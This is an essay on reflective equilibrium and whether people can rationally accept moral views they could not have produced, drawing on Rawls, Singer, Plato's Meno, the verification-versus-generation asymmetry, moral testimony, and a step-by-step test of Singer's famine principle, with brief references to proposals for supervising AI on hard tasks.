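# Reflective equilibrium as a way to accept moral views one could not have produced oneself

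## What reflective equilibrium is, and what it means to be offered a moral view

Reflective equilibrium is a state in which a person's moral principles and moral judgements agree after the person has revised each in light of the other. The American philosopher John Rawls named it in 1971. The term also refers to the method of reaching that state and, as the seminar handout *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007) notes, to a theory of what justifies moral beliefs. The method is the dominant one in moral and political philosophy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*. Most descriptions of it involve one person examining her own convictions. But people also accept moral views that others offer them, including some they could never have worked out alone, and reflective equilibrium is the best-known account of how accepting such views could be rational.

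One such case began in 1970, when Peter Singer, then a graduate student at Oxford, had lunch at Balliol College with a Canadian student named Richard Keshen. They could have salad or spaghetti with a brown sauce. Keshen asked whether the sauce had meat in it, heard that it did and took the salad. Voices from Oxford's *Peter Singer interviewed by Sung Hee Kim* recounts that Singer took the spaghetti and then asked Keshen why he had avoided the meat. Keshen answered that it was simply wrong for humans to treat animals in this way.

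In *Peter Singer*, a profile for the *New Statesman*, Eaton (2021) writes that Singer needed no more persuading. Singer himself describes a slower change, writing on his website that the lunch introduced him to concerns about factory farming and led him to deeper study. In *My family and other animals*, published in Times Higher Education, he recalls meeting other vegetarians through Keshen and feeling challenged to think about how anyone could ethically justify our treatment of animals. Five years after the lunch he published *Animal Liberation*, in which he argues that many animals' interests deserve the same consideration as those of humans.

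The slower version, which is first-hand, is the one that looks like a method. Keshen put to Singer a judgement that Singer had not produced. Singer compared it with his other beliefs and came to accept both the judgement and a general principle behind it. An offered view is a principle, concept or judgement that reaches a person in this way. Endorsement means accepting an offered view after reflection, because of the reasons one sees for it. Keshen offered only a remark about meat, and Singer did most of the philosophical work himself.

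### Adjusting rules and cases to each other

The idea of mutual adjustment also has roots in logic. Kauppinen and Hirvelä (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, trace Rawls's version in part to Nelson Goodman, who argued in 1955 that rules of inference and particular inferences justify each other. Suppose someone reasons that the street is always wet after rain, that the street is wet now, and that it must therefore have rained. A friend states the general rule behind this (if A then B; B; therefore A) and applies it to a dog: if Rex is a cat, Rex is an animal; Rex is an animal; therefore Rex is a cat. Nobody is willing to accept that inference, so we reject the rule, and the inference about the rain loses its support. In other cases people are unwilling to give up the rule, so they reject the inference. Goodman admitted that this is circular but thought the circle virtuous, because the agreement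 between rules and inferences is the only justification either needs.

Rawls had set out a similar procedure for ethics four years before Goodman's book, in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). He proposed collecting the moral judgements most likely to be right, then looking for principles that would yield the same verdicts, case by case, if someone applied them deliberately. The judges had to be people of normal intelligence who know the facts, listen to reasons and can imagine what an interest means to those who have it. Their judgements had to meet seven conditions. The judge must have nothing to fear or gain from the verdict. The case must involve a real conflict of interests, and the judge must have looked into the facts and heard all sides. He must feel certain of his verdict, and other competent judges must agree with him about similar cases at other times. He must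 not have reached the verdict by consciously applying an ethical principle.

That last condition matters a lot for offered views. Rawls included it because a verdict derived from a principle is not an independent test of that principle. A person who has just learned a new principle, and now judges every case by it, is less able to check it.

In the revised edition of his 1971 book *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) keeps a simpler definition. Considered judgements are those a person makes with the ability, opportunity and desire to judge correctly, and he sets aside judgements made hesitantly or out of fright or self-interest. From 1974 he also said explicitly that they may be of any generality, so "one ought to keep one's promises" can be a considered judgement, as can a verdict on a single act. Some philosophers doubt that all the judgements Rawls excludes should be set aside. The Stanford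 Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person with far-right commitments who still finds equality and liberty somewhat appealing, though without much confidence or a clear idea of what they involve. If he has to discard his hesitant judgements, he loses the ones that an offered principle might have built on.

The 2007 handout describes reflective equilibrium as a method in which a person starts with moral judgements, filters them, and proposes principles that would account for those that remain. Wherever a principle and a judgement conflict, the person revises something, and repeats the process until nothing conflicts.

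Take a woman who believes that lying is always wrong. She considers a case in which an armed man comes to her door and asks whether the person he means to kill is inside. The person is in her kitchen, and only a lie will send the man away. Thinking it over calmly, she is confident that she ought to lie. Her rule and her judgement now contradict each other, and there are two ways to restore agreement:

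- She can revise the rule. Lying is wrong except when a lie is the only way to save an innocent life.
- She can revise the judgement. Lying is wrong even here, and what she took for permission to lie was only her readiness to forgive anyone who did.

Either change removes the contradiction, and the recipe doesn't specify which to make. The handout lists the options as choosing arbitrarily, making the change that seems most reasonable, and making the change that actually is most reasonable. Kauppinen and Hirvelä mention one common guide, the person's own confidence in each belief. By that guide most people would change the rule, since they are surer of their judgment about the man at the door than of the word "always" in the rule. But confidence is a fact about the person, and someone brought up to feel very sure of the rule could use the same guide to keep it and change their judgment about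 the man instead.

### Narrow and wide equilibrium

If the woman adds her exception and stops there, she has reached what Rawls calls narrow reflective equilibrium. Her principles fit the judgements she already had, apart from small corrections. Even this can lead her to new views because, as *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* points out, the principles extend her judgements to areas where she began without confidence.

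For wide equilibrium she would also have to weigh rival principles and the arguments for them. One rival is that lying is wrong only when it does more harm than good. Another is that a lie wrongs only a person who has a right to the truth. Both permit the lie at the door, as does her amended rule, so she needs other cases to choose between them. If a burglar asks where she keeps her jewellery, no life is at stake, so her amended rule forbids the lie, while the principle about a right to the truth permits it. The two rivals disagree about a flattering lie that pleases a friend and harms nobody. The first permits it, while the second counts it as a wrong to the friend if friends have a right to the truth. She may end up with a principle very different from the rule she started with, and she could not have made the comparison without knowing the rivals.

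Norman Daniels, whose papers made the wide form standard, added background theories to the considered judgements and moral principles that a person brings into agreement. Background theories are views about such matters as psychology, society or the nature of persons. In an example from Kauppinen and Hirvelä, Rawls assumes that persons are fundamentally separate, so a benefit to one does not make up for a harm to another. Derek Parfit thought the boundaries between persons were less deep, which makes it easier to accept utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. Someone who changes her mind about what a person is may therefore have reason to change her moral principles, even if no new moral case has come up.

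The 2007 handout suggests that this is not quite what Rawls meant. Rawls has people consider alternative moral conceptions directly, while in Daniels's version they seem to consider theories about other things instead. The difference matters for offered views because one person can offer another either a complete rival morality or a new theory of personal identity, but only the rival morality is offered as something to accept or refuse on moral grounds.

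Nobody completes the wide form of reflective equilibrium. Rawls doubts that the set of all possible conceptions is even well defined, and says that the most anyone can do is study those known from the tradition of moral philosophy and any others that occur to her. T. M. Scanlon, who otherwise defends the wide form, objects that once the method includes every view and every argument, it risks becoming the truism that we should assess the arguments for all views on their merits. That objection seems fair, but the method is not entirely empty, because it also depends on the person's own judgements. The Stanford Encyclopedia explains that a principle, however elegant, has no effect on the equilibrium until the person has come to accept it.

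### The place of other people in the method

In his 1951 paper, Rawls gives an example of people giving up a moral judgement in favour of a principle that someone else offers them. People often blame others for traits that those others would have had whatever they had chosen. Rawls imagines someone pointing out to them that this conflicts with the rule that nobody deserves moral condemnation for such traits. On reflection, he writes, they frequently decide that their judgements were incorrect and acknowledge the rule. One of his four tests of a principle is whether it can hold its own in this way against judgements that contradict it. Another is whether competent judges come to accept it after free criticism and open discussion, each having compared it with his own considered judgements. For both tests, the judges need only be able to grasp and apply the principle, not to have devised it.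 Rawls puts less trust in principles that a man might fashion "out of his own head" than in those that account for the judgements of many people.

Rawls keeps this structure in the later book. He defines narrow and wide equilibrium by what a person is "presented with". In the narrow form, she is presented with accounts that more or less match her existing judgements. In the wide form, she is presented with every account to which she might plausibly conform them, along with the philosophical arguments. She may sometimes supply the accounts herself, but because the practical version draws on the tradition of moral philosophy, most of them will be other people's work. Kauppinen and Hirvelä assume this in their worked example, in which an invented inquirer, Oona, wants to know what makes a distribution of wealth just and gets both of her candidate principles from podcasts.

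So other people supply the material, but they don't decide which views one should accept. Rawls writes that, for the purposes of his book, only the views of the reader and the author count, and that the opinions of others serve "only to clear our own heads". On this account, Oona has no reason to accept a principle because a philosopher on a podcast believes it. Endorsement therefore differs from deference, which is accepting a view because an expert holds it.

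In the first edition Rawls went further. He wrote that "moral philosophy is Socratic", meaning that we may want to change our considered judgements once we see the principles that govern them, even if those principles fit the judgements perfectly. For example, a manager makes a hundred decisions about whom to promote, each of which seems fair to him. A colleague then finds that one principle accounts for all hundred, which is that the manager promotes people who remind him of himself. Once the manager sees this, he may want to take back many of the decisions, even though the principle fits every one. So a person can learn something from an offered principle even when it only describes what he was already doing.

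Eggleston (2010) notes in *Practical Equilibrium* that this passage is missing from the revised edition. Rawls kept the remarks about presenting a person with accounts of her sense of justice and about the revisions she may then make, so the role of offers in his theory does not depend on the sentence he dropped.

### Four senses of "could not have produced"

When people say that someone could not have produced a moral view, they may mean only that she had not thought of it. In 1970, for example, Singer had the training to reach Keshen's judgement, but the question had not come up for him. Over the next five years he showed that he could go a good deal further.

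They may mean instead that she lacked the skill or the time. Rawls compares the principles behind a person's sense of justice with the grammar of her native language. She can recognize well-formed sentences at once, but stating the rules requires theoretical constructions far beyond what she explicitly knows. He suspects that a full account of moral capacities may one day need fairly sophisticated mathematics.

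Third, she may have lacked the necessary concepts. Rawls argues that just principles are those people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing whether they will be rich or poor, talented or not. Someone without the concept of a veil of ignorance could not have formed this view, however long she thought about justice.

Finally, the view might be one that she would have dismissed as absurd or wicked if she had thought of it at the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions people who convert to the worldview of a Marx or a Nietzsche, and whose new beliefs are discontinuous with their old ones.

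These differences affect how much the person must do to reach the view. If she had merely not thought of it, or had no time to work it out, her existing judgements may already support it, and narrow equilibrium can be enough. If she lacked a concept, she must learn it before she can make judgements that involve it. The Stanford Encyclopedia allows for this, since it says that a principle may apply to matters on which a person had no prior judgements, and that she can then form new ones that agree or disagree with it. If she would have rejected the view, it contradicts things she is confident of, and she can reach it only through wide equilibrium, in which even her firmest convictions are open to revision.

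We can ask two questions about all of these people. Does the procedure let them take up better moral views than the ones they began with? And does their acceptance of the new views show that those views are better? The second question is worth asking only if "better" means better by some standard other than the person's approval of the view, and some theories of ethics deny that any such standard exists.

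Rawls's texts offer support for two readings of reflective equilibrium. Scanlon, whom Eggleston follows, distinguishes a descriptive reading, on which it yields an accurate portrait of the morality a person holds, from a deliberative reading, on which it is a way of deciding what to believe. Rawls's remark that everyone may be supposed to have "the whole form of a moral conception" within himself suits the descriptive reading. If that reading is right, a person's acceptance of an offered principle is evidence of what she was already committed to. On the deliberative reading, her acceptance is supposed to count in favour of the principle. Critics reply that agreement among a person's beliefs is easy to achieve, since prejudices can agree with one another too.

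Singer told Eaton that he regards the lunch at Balliol as "one of the most fortunate events of my life". He may well be right, but someone could say the same thing just as sincerely after a fellow student had talked him into a worse view and he had spent years adjusting his other beliefs to fit it.

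## Recognising a better moral view without being able to produce it

A person can rationally accept a moral principle she could never have devised only if she has some way of telling whether it is good. If recognising a good moral view once someone has presented it is much easier than producing one, other people's ideas can take her well beyond what she would have reached alone. If it is no easier, she will accept bad views about as readily as good ones.

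In many everyday tasks, recognising a good result is easier than producing one. People who can't cook can tell a good meal from a bad one, and a reviewer can assess a paper in less time than it took to write. Whether this is also true in ethics depends on what a person can check a moral view against.

### The boy in the *Meno*

In the *Meno*, a dialogue from the early fourth century BC, Plato describes a boy who recognises an answer that he could not have found. Socrates draws a square with sides two feet long and an area of four square feet for an enslaved boy who has never studied geometry. He asks the boy how long the sides of a square with twice the area would be. The boy says four feet, but when Socrates draws that square, the boy counts sixteen square feet, which is too many. He sees that the length must be between two and four feet, so he tries three. That gives nine square feet, and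 he admits that he doesn't know.

Socrates goes back to the square of sixteen square feet, which consists of four copies of the original. He draws a diagonal across each copy, so that the four diagonals form a tilted square in the middle. Each diagonal cuts its copy into halves of two square feet, and the tilted square contains four of these halves, so its area is eight square feet. The boy agrees that the side they were looking for is the diagonal of the original square.

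The diagonal is √8 feet long, or about 2.83, and no whole number or fraction equals it exactly. Socrates tells the boy at one point that he may show the line instead of giving a number, but the boy had been looking for a whole number or fraction. He could not have produced the answer in that form, yet he checked it within a minute or two.

He could do so because he knew before he saw any candidate that the square had to have an area of eight, and he could count areas. Counting works the same way for any line, whoever proposes it, so it ruled out his own guesses of four and three for the side length and would also have ruled out a wrong line from Socrates. Socrates does ask leading questions, as some readers complain, but the number of half-squares in the figure doesn't depend on how he phrases them.

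The conversation goes differently on virtue, the dialogue's main subject. Meno, a young aristocrat, proposes that virtue is the ability to rule over people. Socrates asks whether that includes ruling them unjustly, and Meno concedes that it doesn't. By the end the two men have rejected several definitions and settled on none. Early on, Meno asks Socrates how he would recognise virtue if he came across it, since he doesn't know what it is. The boy could answer the same question about his line, because he knows what area the square built on it must have.

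In reflective equilibrium, people test a principle against their considered judgements, much as the boy in Plato's Meno can test an answer by counting half-squares. A woman may be confident, before she hears any principle about lying, that she should lie to the armed man at her door. A principle that forbids the lie then fails her test. Her judgement can serve as a test because she did not derive it from a principle, which is why Rawls in 1951 wanted judgements of this kind. But judgements are a weaker check than areas, because two calm and well-informed people can disagree about a case, whereas everyone who counts the half-squares gets the same number. A person seeking equilibrium is also free to drop the judgement and keep the principle, while the boy could not rescue a wrong guess by deciding that eight was the wrong target. Finally, a moral principle covers an unlimited number of cases,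 and the boy had only one figure to check.

### Problems with solutions that are quick to check

Computer science has a precise version of the idea that checking is easier than finding. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives Sudoku and crosswords as examples. Solving a Sudoku involves trying many candidates against many constraints, while checking a finished grid only requires confirming that every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once.

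Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, uses the factoring of large numbers as an example of a problem whose answer is easier to check than to find. Someone looking for the two prime numbers whose product is 8,051, trying the primes in order, will fail twenty-two times before reaching 83, but can confirm the answer, 83 and 97, with one multiplication. If the primes have a thousand digits each, a computer can still multiply them in a split second, but finding them is practically impossible.

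Computer scientists use the name NP for a class of problems with this feature. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. "Short" and "quickly" mean that the length of the proof and the time needed to check it grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, such as its square or cube. "Does this Sudoku have a solution?" is in NP, for grids of any size, because a correctly completed grid proves that it does. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly without being given a proof. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, though nobody has proved it, and this would mean that for some problems finding a solution is harder than checking one.

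John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend), thinks this gives much less support to the general claim than people suppose. He points out in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the conjecture leaves open how common such problems are.

His counterexample is about programs that halt, meaning they eventually finish running. Writing one is easy, since a program that prints "hello" and stops will do. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it halts. Suppose somebody had such a procedure. She could use it to build a contrary program, which takes the text of any program and uses the procedure to check whether that program would halt when run on its own text. The contrary program then runs forever if the answer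 is yes and halts if the answer is no. When she runs the contrary program on its own text, it does the opposite of what the procedure predicts, so the procedure is wrong about at least one program.

Several people replied to Wentworth that nobody needs a general procedure, because someone who receives a program has to check only that program. The program that prints "hello" is as easy to check as to write, and if a program is too obscure to assess, the recipient can ask for a clearer one. One commenter proposed a better counterexample, in which the particular instance is harder to check than to make. Anyone with a computer can multiply two large primes, but someone who sees only the product will struggle to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. The difficulty disappears if the person who made the number also provides the primes.

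A moral verdict given without reasons leaves the listener to find them, much as a product given without its prime factors leaves someone to work out the factors. Keshen told Singer over lunch that it was wrong to treat animals in this way, and Singer had to look for most of the reasons himself. A view offered with its reasons gives the listener much more to check.

The reply about particular instances applies only partly to ethics. A person can examine a verdict on a single act as a particular instance, but a moral principle covers every case of some kind. To know that the principle is right, she would have to know that it never goes wrong, which is like establishing that a program will never halt. Someone who watches the program for long enough will see it halt if it ever does, but no amount of watching can show that it never will.

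### Why bad principles are easier to recognise than good ones

Goldbach's conjecture is a famous example of the same problem in mathematics. It dates from 1742 and holds that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. A single exception would refute it, and a short program can go through the even numbers in order and halt at the first one it finds. Mathematicians have checked every even number up to four quintillion (4 × 10¹⁸) without finding an exception, but they still don't regard the conjecture as proved.

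Moral principles can fail in the same way. Average utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome is the one in which people's average well-being is highest. Imagine a world of a million people in torment, each with a well-being of −100, where anything below zero is worse than not living. If another million people are added, each at −90, the average rises to −95. According to average utilitarianism the world has improved, although the only change is that a million more people are in torment. Most people who hear this example can see that it counts against the principle, even though few would have thought of it and they could not have built a theory of population ethics.

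No finite number of cases establishes a principle with the same force. Two principles can give the same verdict in a hundred cases and different verdicts in the next, as the rival rules about lying did when the burglar asked about the jewellery. Cases can still raise a person's confidence, by an amount that depends on how often a bad principle would go wrong. Suppose she thinks a principle is as likely to be good as bad, that a good one would always give the right verdict, and that a bad one would do so in four cases out of five. If the principle passes ten cases picked at random, she should be about 90 per cent confident that it is good, because a bad one had only about an 11 per cent chance of passing them all (0.8¹⁰). But if a bad principle would go wrong in only one case in a hundred, the same ten successes raise her confidence from 50 per cent to only about 53. Both figures are too high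 if the person offering the principle chose the cases.

Computer scientists have a separate class, co-NP, for problems in which the "no" answers have short proofs that are quick to check. A commenter on Wentworth's post compared it to confirming that a plan contains no hidden message. Pointing to a message would prove that there is one, but reading the plan without finding any does little to show that there is none. Testing a moral principle is closer to this than to checking a Sudoku solution.

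Counterexamples in ethics are also less decisive than those in arithmetic, because a person can reject the judgement about the case. Philosophers call this move a Moorean shift, after G. E. Moore, who was surer that he had hands than of any premise in an argument that he might not have them. Gwern, an essayist, applies it to the ancient proofs that nothing moves or changes, which he thinks one can only dismiss. Similarly, if someone tells a committed utilitarian that his view would have a surgeon kill one patient and use the organs to save five, he may reply that he is surer of his principle than of his judgement that this would be wrong.

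So a counterexample proves only that the principle and the judgement can't both be right, but that is still more than a confirming case can prove. The person knows that she has made a mistake somewhere, and if the judgement is one of her firmest, the mistake is probably in the principle.

Other people can help here by offering objections as well as principles. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the AI researcher Jan Leike notes that people are bad at finding all the bugs in a large program, but if a language model points to a possible bug, they can much more easily tell whether it is real. Similarly, whoever thought of adding the second million people gave everyone considering average utilitarianism a possible fault to check. But as a commenter on Wentworth's post said, fixing each fault as someone points it out is useful but never shows that there are none left.

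### Recognising philosophy above one's own level

Perhaps people can instead recognise good moral thinking by the quality of the reasoning, without checking the conclusion. Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, argues for this in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a 2026 essay in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought. He claims that people are generally better at recognising good philosophy than at doing it. For example, it is easier to know that Derek Parfit is doing very good philosophy than to do philosophy at his level.

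The example is partly convincing. Readers can see that Parfit draws careful distinctions, invents revealing cases and takes objections seriously, even if they couldn't do this themselves. But recognising his skill hasn't led philosophers to agree about whether he was right. Many who admire his work think his conclusions are wrong, including those about what persons are.

Adelstein bases a proposal for AI systems on this claim. Human philosophers would grade AI systems on their philosophical competence, and developers would use the grades to improve them. If philosophers can judge work somewhat above their own level, the result should be systems that do philosophy better than most philosophers. Those systems would then grade the next generation, and so on. The graders would assess the reasoning rather than whether they agreed with the answer, although a sufficiently absurd answer would still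 lower the grade. Developers could also train several different systems this way and trust them where they converge.

He doesn't claim that this would certainly work. He puts the chance that the world could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions at about 60 per cent. He also allows that an ideal follower of Kant may be neither better nor worse at philosophy than an ideal utilitarian, in which case successive generations could become more and more skilful without ever agreeing. His reply is that a certain level of competence in biology lets people see that the theory of evolution is true, and that presumably some level of philosophical competence does the same for certain moral theories. But biologists also had fossils and breeding experiments to check the theory against. Whether ethics has anything comparable is the point in dispute, so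 the analogy doesn't settle it. (He also discusses choosing methods of reasoning by their record on questions with checkable answers.)

Mistakes could also build up. Suppose each generation of graders has a 5 per cent chance of rewarding a persuasive error that all later generations inherit. The chance of avoiding any such error for ten generations is about 60 per cent (0.95¹⁰). The human philosophers would have graded only the first generation, and they might be unable to follow the tenth. According to Forethought, when Adelstein discussed the idea on a podcast, his host Fin Moorhouse doubted that repeated self-evaluation would work well enough. The two also asked whether people could tell that an AI system was better than any human at philosophy.

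One reader of the essay on Forethought's site wrote that it was not at all obvious that people are better at recognising good philosophy than at doing it. The reader argued that moral progress comes mostly from dealing with the world and not from thought alone. We believe that stars go on existing after they leave the observable universe, though nobody can check, because we have a well-supported model of physics, and the reader thinks ethics is no different. If that is right, people may need to see how a moral view works out in practice before they can recognise it as better, and a grader who only reads arguments will not see this.

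Leike's post *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022) prompted a discussion of the fields in which good answers are easy to recognise. One participant said that in mathematics, physics and computer science it is massively easier to recognise a good answer than to produce one, even where nobody has stated a formal theorem. He thought the gap was much smaller in other fields, where everything rests on complicated judgements. Another put philosophy at the opposite end of the range from mathematics, because its concepts are less exact. Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, describes philosophy as central to how people extend their concepts and practices to new contexts. This suggests why philosophy is hard to check, since people in a new context have no settled practice to compare an answer with.

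A further worry in that discussion came from a commenter writing about proposals for making AI safe. He said that people can too readily accept an informal argument that seems sound when they haven't noticed its mistake, and he cited the history of philosophy and of cryptography as evidence. His opponent answered that recognising a good cipher is plainly easier than inventing one, even if people often make mistakes. The commenter then asked how much effort had gone into each. He guessed that designing AES, a very widely used cipher, took perhaps a tenth of the effort people had spent learning what makes a cipher good, for example by discovering the attacks it must withstand. Even after that work, nobody has yet proved that AES is secure.

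Recognising a better moral view can depend on work other people have already done, which seems to be the best objection to the idea that recognition is easy. Someone who sees in a moment what is wrong with average utilitarianism is using an example that took other people years to find. Without it, she might have accepted the principle, which sounds reasonable enough.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander describes how even a careful reader can fail to recognise the better view. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* he recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history in a way that historians reject. The book seemed obviously correct to him. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed just as obviously correct, as did the replies to them. He did not know enough ancient history to judge which side was right, and feeling convinced could not make up for that.

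Leike distinguishes two claims about people's ability to evaluate proposals. The strong claim is that people can tell all the good proposals from the bad ones, or at least never accept a bad one. He thinks this is probably false. He is fairly optimistic about the weaker claim, that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at generating them. He adds that accepting a bad proposal matters more than rejecting a good one, since one can always ask for more proposals. The same applies in ethics, where someone who rejects a good principle may come across it again, but someone who accepts a bad one may start to revise her other beliefs to fit it.

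How often she accepts a bad one depends partly on what people offer her. Another participant imagined that 2²⁰⁰ possible proposals would look promising to a reviewer and that only 2¹⁰⁰ of those would be correct. A proposal picked at random from the promising ones would then almost certainly be wrong. The objection was that this argument would apply equally to proposals by human beings, who don't write at random and sometimes do good work. The argument's defender agreed that the process behind a proposal matters, and thought that people could trust a process as well as an output. So when a person can't fully check a moral view, it matters whether whoever devised it was trying to get it right.

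### Understanding a view and taking someone's word for it

If the source of a view matters so much, a person might skip the checking and believe whoever is most likely to be right. Alison Hills gives an example in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat but realises that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking them through, she asks a friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong. Eleanor believes it because the friend is usually reliable.

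Hills accepts that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but thinks she lacks moral understanding, which Hills explains as a set of abilities. Suppose eating meat is wrong because it makes animals suffer for a small pleasure. Someone who understands this can follow an explanation of it and give one in her own words. She can draw the conclusion from the reason, and identify the reason when given the conclusion. She can also do both in similar cases, so if she learns how a fur farm treats its animals, she can work out for herself whether buying fur is wrong and why. Hills thinks understanding matters because acting well includes doing the right thing for the reasons that make it right, and Eleanor can't do that if she has no idea what the reasons are.

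Of these abilities, only following an explanation is purely a matter of recognition. The others require a person to produce something, even if only a restatement or a verdict on the next case. So a person who could never have devised a principle still has to produce a little herself before she understands it.

In *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (2009), Sarah McGrath asks why it seems worse to rely on another person's word in ethics than elsewhere, even when we know the relevant facts and defer only on the moral question. Few of us would mind if a man believed his mechanic about his brakes, but we would find it odd if he knew all the relevant facts about the death penalty and thought it wrong only because a friend had said so. Yet if there are moral facts, and some people know them better than others, deferring to those people ought to be just as sensible. One possible explanation is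 that we can't identify the experts. We can check a weather forecaster's record against the weather, but we can check a moral adviser's record only against our own moral judgements.

David Enoch argues in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) that people should still defer sometimes. He imagines a man who tends to support his country's wars when they begin. A friend tends to oppose them, and each time the man later comes to think that the friend was right. Now the country is considering another war, which the man supports and the friend opposes. Enoch argues that the man should defer, because relying on his own judgement in order to understand the matter for himself would increase the risk that he helps to do a serious wrong to others. Enoch agrees that something is missing when a person defers, but he doesn't think its absence justifies exposing others to that risk.

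His argument is persuasive for urgent decisions, and it is compatible with what Hills says about understanding. The man can oppose the war on his friend's word and keep trying to see why the friend is right. But the argument still requires recognition. The man trusts his friend because he looked back at the earlier wars and concluded each time that the friend had judged better. If those conclusions were mistaken, so is his reason for deferring.

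Someone who accepts a view through reflective equilibrium has to do more than defer, but she doesn't have to follow every step of the reasoning and can take the facts on trust. Most readers of *Animal Liberation* have never visited a factory farm and rely on Singer's reports of what happens there, but their moral conclusion is no less their own.

She can also take technical steps on trust. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if individuals and society both have preferences that satisfy certain conditions of rationality, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then what is good for society must be a weighted sum of what is good for individuals. Even if she knows no mathematics, she can accept a mathematician's word that this follows. She still has to judge whether a society's preferences ought to satisfy the conditions, because these are the argument's moral assumptions.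 They may also contain a flaw that is easy to miss, so if she finds the conclusion hard to believe, she should ask what each condition rules out.

A reasonable minimum is that she can state the main reason for the view, apply it to a new case without asking the person who offered it, and name something that would lead her to give it up. She can meet these conditions to different degrees. Socrates says that the boy's new opinions are like a dream, and that he will need to answer the same questions many times and in different ways before he has knowledge. One could test his progress by asking him to double the area of a square with five-foot sides. If he draws the diagonal and counts the halves, he can use the method without help, though he would never have thought of it himself.

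Near the end of the dialogue, Socrates adds that a man with a true opinion about the road to Larissa will guide travellers as well as a man who knows the way. But people don't hold on to true opinions reliably until they have worked out the reasons for them. If her friend is right, Eleanor has a true opinion but not the reason for it. When another equally reliable friend tells her that there is nothing wrong with eating meat, she will have no way to choose between them. If she understood the first friend's reason, she could ask the second friend what was wrong with it.

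## How a person tests and accepts an offered principle, step by step

Unlike Eleanor's friend, Singer gave his reasons when he offered the public a moral principle. He wrote *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (Singer, 1972) in November 1971, when at least nine million refugees from East Bengal needed food, shelter and medical care. The paper argued that people in rich countries were acting wrongly by giving so little.

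Suppose a reader, Ruth, thinks anyone who walks past a drowning child has a duty to rescue it. She also thinks that giving money to strangers in distant countries is generous but optional. Singer expected most of his readers to hold both views and thought his principle would make them give up the second.

### Stating the principle and deriving its verdicts

Singer's strong version of the principle is that we ought to prevent something bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. His moderate version is that we ought to prevent something very bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. He believes the strong version but argues from the moderate one because he thinks it is undeniable.

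The strong version would require Ruth to keep giving until another pound would cause her or her dependants as much suffering as it prevented, which would leave her nearly as poor as a refugee. The moderate version would let her stop if giving more would mean losing something that matters.

Ruth decides to test the moderate version. To apply it, she must decide what counts as morally significant, because Singer leaves that to each reader. The philosopher John Arthur objected that someone could regard being fashionably dressed as significant, so the principle would require little of them. In a later postscript, Singer concedes that this makes the moderate version too weak. But he thinks most people will admit that they spend considerable sums on things that have no moral significance by their own standards, and Ruth admits that she does.

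Ruth can now work out what the principle implies. In Singer's own example, a child is drowning in a shallow pond. Wading in would only muddy Ruth's clothes, so the principle requires her to save the child, as she already thought she should. To apply it to the refugees, she also needs to know that her money would prevent something very bad and that she can spare it. Singer argues that relief organisations with expert observers on the spot can direct aid to a refugee in Bengal almost as well as Ruth could help someone on her own street. She can spare the money because she is about to spend it on a coat that she doesn't need to keep warm. The principle implies that she ought to give that money away, and that buying the coat instead is wrong.

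### Finding the conflict

Ruth now has three beliefs that can't all be true:

- If she can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant, she ought to do it.
- By giving away the price of the coat, she can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant.
- She has no duty to give away the price of the coat.

Ruth could escape the conflict by giving up her factual belief about what her money would do. She might think that famine relief only postpones starvation unless population growth slows. Singer takes this possibility seriously, but says that she ought then to support population control instead of food aid. She might also think that private donations let governments avoid their responsibilities. Singer finds it more plausible that a government will take a lack of donations as a sign that its citizens don't care. Unless Ruth has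 good reason to think that her refusal would bring about government aid, refusing just leaves people to suffer.

If the factual claims are true, she has to choose between the principle and her judgement about giving. The pond case supports the principle, but it supports many narrower principles equally well. So she looks for a difference between the pond and the famine that would let her keep both her original judgements.

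### Looking for a relevant difference

The obvious difference is distance. Singer replies that anyone who accepts some principle of impartiality can't discount a person merely for being far away. Distance used to matter indirectly, because people knew little about what strangers abroad needed and had no quick way to get it to them.

Ruth can check this by changing the distance and keeping everything else the same. Suppose she is watching live video of a child drowning in a pool ten thousand miles away, and can drain the pool by pressing a button. If she thinks she must press it, distance in itself doesn't make giving optional.

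She might also point out that she alone can save the child in the pond, whereas millions of people could help the refugees. Singer asks us to imagine other people around the pond who have noticed the child and are doing nothing. Few of us would think their inaction excuses us from helping.

Singer also considers a subtler argument about numbers. If everyone in Ruth's position gave £5, there would be enough for all the refugees, and she has no reason to give more than the others, so she need give only £5. He says the mistake is to infer what Ruth should do when most people don't give from what would happen if everyone did. Other people's behaviour matters only through its effects. If they have already given enough, her money would not prevent any more suffering.

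An online *Study Guide* to the essay lists salience, repeatability and emergencies as other topics for objections. Repeatability looks the most promising for Ruth. Few people come across a drowning child, but there is always another stranger in need. She can test this too, by imagining that she passes a different drowning child every morning and that each rescue ruins a coat. She is sure that she must save the first child and the tenth, but less sure that she must carry on until she can no longer afford decent clothes.

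This does seem to be a relevant difference, but it doesn't justify her original judgement. A limit on how much she must sacrifice would let her stop at some point, but not refuse from the start. The moderate principle may already include such a limit, since someone who has sacrificed that much has arguably lost something morally significant.

### Revising, amending or rejecting

Ruth can accept the principle and revise her judgement about giving, but she would then have to revise other judgements too. She has always praised people who give and never blamed those who don't, and Singer argues that the line between duty and charity can't stay where she draws it.

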